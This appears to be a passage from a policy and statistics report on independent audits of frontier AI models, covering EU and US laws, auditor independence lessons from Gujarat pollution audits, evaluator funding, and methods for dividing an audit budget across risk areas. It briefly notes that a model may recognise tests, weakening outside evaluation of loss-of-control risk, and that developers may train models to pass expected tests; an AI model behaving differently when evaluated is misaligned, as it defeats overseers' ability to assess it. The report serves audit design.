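The European Union asks the most of developers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are in this group. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, compared with the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, which would be about $2.4 billion for Anthropic.

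California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers, as Nolan (2025) reports in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*. The law doesn't require the companies to hire an outside auditor.

Newsom has also signed SB 813, according to the Office of Sen. McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. This law sets up a voluntary system in which independent organisations assess AI models. It takes effect in January 2027, and the state has until January 2028 to certify those organisations, The Next Web reported. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Since developers can choose not to take part, SB 813 may improve the supply of auditors without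 creating much demand for them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would go further. It has two main tiers, based on a developer's finances over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework |
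| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed organisation, with a report at least every six months |

Anthropic would almost certainly be in the top tier. The small developer would owe nothing, because the bill covers only companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

That threshold is a serious weakness. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less computing than the threshold, they would not count as frontier models under the bill, even though some of them advanced the state of the art. Officials could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, while better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a dangerous model.

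The bill's test for acceptable risk is also loose, because a developer passes if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $50 billion of expected benefits and $10 billion of expected harm would pass, even if another $64 million of testing could prevent half that harm.

Fines for skipping an assessment could reach $1 million a day. In the delay example, Anthropic would lose $4.4 million in sales each day it waited, so paying the fine could be cheaper than complying. The government could also ask a court to order compliance, which would probably deter a large company more than the fine.

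The bill is not close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, shows that the House referred it to committee on July 23, 2026. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If a later version passed, it could override parts of California's SB 53. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the current bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for third-party auditing of catastrophic risks, and names SB 53 as one of the laws the bill targets.

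### Auditors that the audited company pays

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would hire its own auditor. It could pay for the yearly audit, but the payment could not depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The best evidence on whether such rules are enough comes from Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution.

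Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 industrial plants with the state's environmental regulator. Half of the plants in each of two regions kept the existing system. The experiment changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
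- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to pay for the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how accurate its readings were.

The existing system worked badly. Plants told the researchers that they could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300. Taking the readings cost more than that, so some auditors were presumably making readings up. When the independent agency checked a sample of these plants, it found that 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

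Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants normally differ), mostly at the dirtiest plants.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

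The old system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited how many plants each could audit, stopped a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could ban auditors who cheated. These rules failed because an auditor that reported honestly risked losing the client. A state registry of AI auditors, or a ban on payments that depend on results, would not remove that risk.

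The FRONTIER Act contains partial versions of two of Gujarat's changes. Officials could order a new assessment to check an earlier one, and could revoke an assessor's licence if it missed serious failures. But the checks would happen only when officials asked for them, and developers would still choose their assessors.

The same reforms could be less effective for AI audits than for pollution audits. A second team can check a pollution reading by measuring the chimney again, but two good teams may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Randomly assigning auditors also requires a large pool of them, which AI doesn't yet have. Repeat checks are easier to adopt, because a second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same checkpoint for about 20% more than the original cost of the tests.

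### Other sources of money

A pooled fee would be closer to the Gujarat system. Each developer would pay a levy into a fund, and a regulator or an independent board would choose and pay the auditors. At 0.1% of revenue, Anthropic would contribute $81 million a year, enough for eight of the $10 million assessments METR has described. The small developer would pay $20,000 and could receive testing worth much more than that if its model turned out to be dangerous.

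The US nuclear regulator already collects most of its budget from the companies it oversees. Its experience suggests that this arrangement has a weakness, because companies that pay for a regulator have a strong reason to lobby over what it does. The registration fees in the FRONTIER Act would cover only the cost of registering developers, so they would not fund audits.

Public funding means that auditors don't depend directly on the industry for money. It pays for the UK AI Security Institute, and the EU has appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. According to The Next Web, the panel can issue an alert about a dangerous model, which allows the European Commission to use its investigative powers. But governments can cut these budgets, and they struggle to match the salaries that AI companies offer. Taxpayers also pay for a risk that the developers create and profit from.

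METR relies mainly on donations, which make it easier to publish an unwelcome finding, although donors can change their minds and a company's rivals may question the donors' motives. Personal ties can also affect independence. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports criticism of evaluators' ties to the companies they examine. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to a researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said the appointment came after the investigation had ended. Evaluators will often have such ties in a field this small, so they should disclose them and keep the people concerned out of the relevant decisions.

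Free credits covered most of the cost of the Hugging Face investigation. A developer that can stop such credits at any time has some power over how far an investigation goes.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter calls for evaluators to have funding they can count on even when their findings are unflattering, and to have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Developers could meet much of the funding condition by committing a fixed amount of compute at the start of each year and letting evaluators decide how to use it. Evaluators would also need enough money of their own to run some of the analysis on another company's models, so that they don't rely solely on the model under investigation to analyze the evidence.

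## Dividing a fixed budget between risk areas

An auditor with a fixed budget has to divide it between everyday harms, cyber misuse, biological misuse and loss of control. The best division depends heavily on whether the auditor wants to measure how often a model does harm or to prevent as much damage as possible.

### Measuring an overall harm rate

Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of an overall harm rate that a budget can buy. It sets the number of tests in each area in proportion to:

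W × S / √c

W is the area's weight, such as its share of all conversations. S is the standard deviation of its results (how much they vary from one test to the next), and c is the cost of one test. If a test records only harm or no harm, and the harm rate is p, then S is √(p × (1 − p)).

The formula comes from comparing the benefit of one more test in each area. An area with n tests contributes W² × S² / n to the variance of the overall estimate, and another test reduces that by about W² × S² / n². The auditor keeps buying whichever test gives the largest reduction per dollar. Eventually W² × S² / (c × n²) is the same in every area, and solving for n gives the formula. *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) made the rule famous, although other statisticians had found it earlier.

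Suppose 90% of a model's use is ordinary chat, where the harm rate is 1% and each test costs 5 cents. The other 10% is agent work, where the harm rate is 10% and each test costs $100. Under the rule, $10,000 buys about 12,500 chat tests and 94 agent tests, so 94% of the money goes to agent work. The overall harm rate is 1.9%, and the standard error of the estimate is 0.32 percentage points. Spending $5,000 on each kind of test would raise the standard error to 0.43 points.

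Kadane explains in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* that small departures from the best allocation barely change the precision, so an auditor who gets the inputs slightly wrong loses little. Kadane worked on an audit of a government database in which the planners could guess the relative costs of different checks, but their guess at the total cost could have been wrong by a factor of five. The solution was to rank the checks by how much each one reduced the variance per dollar, then work down the list until the money ran out. This would also suit an AI auditor whose access may end early, but the estimate will be biased if the results influence when the auditor stops.

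Neyman allocation is a poor guide to rare, severe harms because it counts every harm equally. If one conversation in 10,000 in the example above concerned dangerous biology, with a harm rate of 1% and tests at 5 cents each, biology would get about one test. The auditor could multiply each area's weight by the loss from a typical harm, so that the audit estimates expected loss. But an auditor can measure a loss precisely without finding the faults that cause it.

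### Preventing the most loss

To prevent as much loss as possible, the auditor needs two numbers for each area. V is the preventable expected loss, meaning the loss the developer would avoid if the auditor found every fault in time. The other number, k, measures how fast money buys detection. If the auditor spends b in an area:

loss prevented = V × (1 − e^(−k × b))

This is the curve used earlier to set the total budget, except that a larger k now means faults are cheaper to find. The next dollar spent in the area prevents a loss of:

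V × k × e^(−k × b)

Each dollar should go to the area where this return is highest. Spending in an area lowers its return, and once it falls to the level of the next-best area, the auditor funds both. When the budget runs out, the return is the same in every funded area and no higher in any unfunded one.

*On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (Hong, 2023) traces the method to the US Navy's search for submarines in the Second World War. In one of the paper's examples, a target is in one of two places, and k is 1 in both. If the searcher thinks there is an 80% chance that the target is in the first place, the first 1.4 units of effort should all go there. Any further effort should be divided equally between the two.

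The following example divides $4 million between four risk areas. All the inputs are invented.

| Area | V | k per $1 million | Loss prevented by the first dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday harms | $20 million | 2 | $40 |
| Cyber misuse | $60 million | 0.5 | $30 |
| Biological misuse | $100 million | 0.1 | $10 |
| Loss of control | $100 million | 0.2 | $20 |

The auditor first spends on everyday harms, which have the smallest V but the highest return. Spending on cyber misuse starts when the return on everyday harms has fallen to $30, and spending on loss of control starts when the returns on both have fallen to $20. The budget runs out when all three returns have fallen to about $13.70, with about $0.54 million spent on everyday harms, $1.57 million on cyber misuse and $1.89 million on loss of control. Biological misuse gets nothing, because even the first dollar spent on it would prevent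 only $10 of loss.

### Why a large risk can get nothing

Biological misuse is tied for the largest risk in the example, but the current tests for it find too little per dollar. With k at 0.1, $1 million of testing has less than a 10% chance of finding a given biological misuse fault, compared with an 86% chance of finding an everyday fault.

If a better test doubled k for biology to 0.2, the best split would become about $0.46 million for everyday harms, $1.27 million for cyber misuse, and $1.14 million each for biological misuse and loss of control. The total loss prevented would rise by $3.5 million, so the auditor should be willing to pay up to that much to develop the test, and more if it would also work on later models.

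A larger budget would also change the result, because biology starts to receive money once the total passes about $6.4 million. If the auditor kept spending until the next dollar prevented only one dollar of loss, the budget would be about $47 million, and biology would get the largest share, $23 million. Areas where faults are hard to find are funded last, but they can take the most money when the budget is large.

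Spending nothing on auditing a risk area does not mean the risk is acceptable. The best $4 million split still leaves over 70% of the preventable loss, including all $100 million from biological misuse. A developer should consider this remaining loss when deciding whether to release the model and what safeguards to add.

The smooth curve also doesn't show that some tests come only in large units. The laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, and a tenth of that money would not have bought a tenth of the evidence. In the example, spending $1.9 million on such a trial would leave $29.6 million more in losses elsewhere, so to be worthwhile the trial would need about a 30% chance of preventing the $100 million biological loss. If four developers in the same position shared the cost, each would need the trial to prevent only $6.7 million in losses. Expensive biology trials are therefore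 a good use of a common fund, even when no developer could justify paying for one alone.

### Simpler ways to divide the money

The table compares the best split with three simpler ones, using the original inputs. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Split | Everyday | Cyber | Biological | Loss of control | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.54 | 1.57 | 0 | 1.89 | 77.3 |
| At least 0.5 for each area | 0.50 | 1.44 | 0.50 | 1.56 | 75.1 |
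| Equal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68.5 |
| In proportion to V | 0.29 | 0.86 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 67.8 |

Dividing the money according to the size of each risk does slightly worse than dividing it equally. *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) found in simulations that ranking risks by simple formulas such as probability times impact could achieve as little as 60% of the best possible reduction in risk. Ranking them by risk reduction per dollar achieved 98% to 100%, except with the smallest budgets.

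The standard approach in internal auditing, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, puts the most effort where the risk remaining after existing controls is highest. In their illustrative list of risks, cyber misuse, stolen model weights and weapons development all score 15. An auditor can't tell from these scores which of the three to test first, because they don't include the cost of finding a fault. The approach does have the advantage that nobody has to estimate k.

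Guaranteeing every area at least $0.5 million reduces the loss prevented by only $2.2 million, or about 3%. That is a reasonable price for some protection against a badly wrong estimate of V or k.

### Four views, two numbers

The main views on where to spend an audit budget amount to different beliefs about V and k.

Supporters of broad automated testing believe that cheap tests have a high k and that a lot of preventable loss comes from common faults, and their case depends on both beliefs. If automation raised k to 1 for every severe risk and k for everyday harms fell to 1, the rule would allocate nothing to everyday harms and about $1.5 million to each of the two largest risks.

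People who would concentrate on rare, severe harms believe V for those harms is large enough to make up for a low k. If V for biological misuse were $1 billion instead of $100 million, the whole $4 million would go to biology, even with k at 0.1.

The argument for inside access is that it can raise k, especially for loss of control, where outside testing can be almost useless if the model recognises tests. Suppose access costs $1 million before any testing begins. If it doubles k for loss of control, the total loss prevented rises from $77 million to $82 million, even though only $3 million is left for tests. If it raises k by only 50%, the total falls to $73 million. Goyal and colleagues found that access helped much more with detecting lies than with measuring fairness, so an auditor should estimate the gain in k separately for each area.

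The case for checks during training and after release is mostly a claim about V. Finding a fault during training gives the developer more time to correct it, so more of the loss is preventable. Checks after release can have a high k for faults that appear only in real use, but V is low if the harm is irreversible. An auditor could treat each stage as a separate area with its own V and k. The budget could then fund both pre-release tests for weapons risks and post-release monitoring for everyday harms.

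### Choosing as results arrive

The auditor could start by spending $0.1 million in each area, reserve $0.4 million for random checks, and assign the remaining $3.2 million as results come in. It should write down beforehand what it expects to find, so it can tell which results are surprising. If the first cyber tests found enough to double the estimate of V for cyber misuse, that area's total would rise by about $1 million, nearly all of it taken from loss of control.

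The best recent test of this idea is by Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*. They used 824 recorded attempts by an AI agent at 70 airline customer-service tasks, and scored each task from 1 to 5 for how much a failure would matter. Looking up a booking scored 1, and an irreversible action scored 5. Their method, Thompson sampling, works like this:

1. For each task, the tester keeps a range of plausible failure rates.
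2. The tester draws one rate at random from each range and multiplies it by the task's score.
3. The tester runs the task with the highest result and updates its range.

A task with few results has a wide range of plausible failure rates, so the method sometimes draws a high rate for it and tries it again. The best version of the method also used features of each task, such as whether it involved a payment, to estimate its failure rate before the first try.

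With 50 trials, this version found 86% of the severity-weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight could have found. Spreading the trials evenly found 25% and used about a third of them on tasks that never failed, compared with 2.8% for the adaptive method. The advantage shrank as the budget grew. With 700 trials, the adaptive method found 99.7% and spreading them evenly found 81%. Most of the gain at 50 trials doesn't require sophisticated statistics. A much simpler rule, which usually picked the task with the highest product of score and observed failure rate and chose at random 10% of the time, found 82%.

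These results probably overstate the benefit for safety audits. By Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's figures, more than 40% of evenly spread trials failed, so the method had many failures to learn from. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 trials will almost certainly not appear in the first 50. The measure also counts every repeat of the same failure, though an auditor learns much less from a tenth failure on one task than from a first failure on another. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a task that received few trials as safe.

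### How a small first round can mislead

An adaptive version of Neyman allocation has a similar weakness. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes asking each question a few times, estimating how much the answers vary, and dividing the remaining budget accordingly. But if an area has a harm rate of 1%, a first round of 50 tests has a 61% chance of showing no harm. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula gives the area no more tests. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a result by Cai and Rafi that a small first round can make the final estimate less precise than an even split would.

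*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) avoids this by using Thompson sampling for the unknown standard deviations. On a collection of online comments, the method reduced squared error by 7% to 14% compared with an equal split. Simpler adaptive rules could do more than ten times worse after a very small first round. An auditor who can't use a method like this should probably keep the split fairly even.

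Another option is to use a cheaper model's answers to decide how to divide the tests of a more expensive one. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a smaller model answered each question ten times, and questions on which its answers disagreed got more of the expert marking. This saved 22.9% of the marking on average. The allocation formula never gave one group of questions more than about 1.7 times as many tests per question as another, which limited the damage if the smaller model was a poor guide. An auditor could use a developer's previous release in the same way, though the experiment tested knowledge and reasoning, not safety.

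For biology, with k at 0.1, a small first round of $0.1 million has only a 1% chance of finding a given fault, so a clean result barely changes the estimate of V. The auditor would do better to plant known faults and count how many the tests find, which would at least improve the estimate of k.

How the random checks are chosen also matters. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) is about how the US tax authority could combine audits that recover money with audits that estimate how much tax people fail to pay. Choosing only the most suspicious returns recovered a lot of money but gave a badly biased estimate of the total. Even a small random share greatly reduced the bias. Giving every return a known chance of selection and weighting the results accordingly removed the bias entirely, but made the estimate less precise. An AI auditor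 could do the same by recording each transcript's chance of selection.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Nobody knows V for a catastrophe. Since the loss prevented is proportional to V, an auditor who is unsure of it can use the average of the plausible values, weighted by their probabilities. If the auditor gives a 90% chance that V for biological misuse is $100 million and a 10% chance that it is $1 billion, the average is $190 million. Using that average instead of $100 million raises biology's share of the $4 million budget from nothing to $1.4 million. An auditor who uses only the most likely value will tend to spend too little on severe harms. But the result depends heavily on the 10%, which is a guess.

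Hong proves a more general limit. The best plan for one set of beliefs is best only if those beliefs are right, and under fairly mild conditions some other set of beliefs would have given a better chance of finding the target at every moment. In the example with two places, if the target is in the second, the first 1.4 units of effort are wasted. The searcher can't know in advance which beliefs would have been better, so the result doesn't supply a better plan, but it does give auditors a good reason to try several plausible sets of inputs before settling on one.

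It may also be wrong to summarise a test with a single k. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that no one measure captures how informative an evaluation is, and that the burden of an evaluation includes access to sensitive parts of a model as well as money. The formula is still useful when two experts want different splits, because it helps them check whether they disagree about the size of the risk or the quality of the tests. Planted faults can help settle only disagreements about test quality.

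### Tests that inform several areas

The rule treats the four areas as separate, but some work improves tests in all of them. Suppose a study of how to make tests harder for a model to recognise costs $0.5 million and raises k by 20% in every area. Spending the remaining $3.5 million on tests would then prevent $80.0 million of loss, compared with $77.3 million if the full $4 million went to tests without the study. If the study helped only one area, it would not be worth buying, whichever area that was. Each area's team would therefore decline to pay for it if they considered only the benefit to their own area.

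*What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that ranking projects one at a time generally fails when their benefits are uncertain and correlated, and recommends comparing whole combinations instead. With a few dozen possible tests, an auditor could do this on an ordinary computer. Two tests that find the same faults are also worth less together than the sum of their separate values.

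### Developers who adapt to the plan

If a developer knows that auditors won't test biology, it has less reason to look for biological faults itself. It may also train its model to do well on the tests it expects. Faults could then become more common in biology, and k could fall in the tested areas as the tests become familiar.

A minimum budget reduces this problem only a little. Spending $0.5 million on biology gives a 4.9% chance of finding a given fault. In the inspection game, that chance deters a developer from hiding the fault only if the penalty is at least about 20 times what the developer gains by hiding it. The random reserve may help more, since the developer can't tell in advance where the auditor will spend it.

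### Results that change no decision

A test prevents no loss if the developer would do the same thing whatever the result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Releasing an unsafe model would cost $100 million, and holding back a safe one would cost $20 million. Without a test, the expected cost is $10 million for releasing the model and $18 million for holding it back, so the developer should release it.

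A test that catches 60% of unsafe models and never raises a false alarm would cut the expected cost to $4 million, so it is worth up to $6 million. If it also raised an alarm for 10% of safe models, it would be worth $4.2 million. If it raised an alarm for 40% of them, it would be worth nothing, because an alarm would raise the chance that the model is unsafe to only 14%, and releasing the model would still be cheaper. The release rule that Kaur uses gives the same answer.

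Some tests also run longer than they need to. *ParEvalLayer* (2026) replayed evaluations of AI agents to see how early a tester could have stopped and still reached the same conclusions. On three benchmarks, 15% to 25% of the tasks were enough. One benchmark of software repairs required 90%, and on another, 95% was not enough. An auditor can therefore save a lot by stopping some tests early, but needs a rule for deciding when that is safe.

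Better inputs may help more than a better rule. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026), which studies how to assign work to different models on a limited budget, concludes that the main opportunity is better information about the models rather than more elaborate optimisation with the same information. The same is probably true of audits, where the estimates of V and k are much less precise than the arithmetic.

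Before buying a test, the auditor should ask the developer what it would do after each possible result. If the developer would do the same thing whatever the result, the auditor should usually spend the money on another test. An exception is a test whose result would matter to someone else, such as a regulator or a team building safeguards for the next model.
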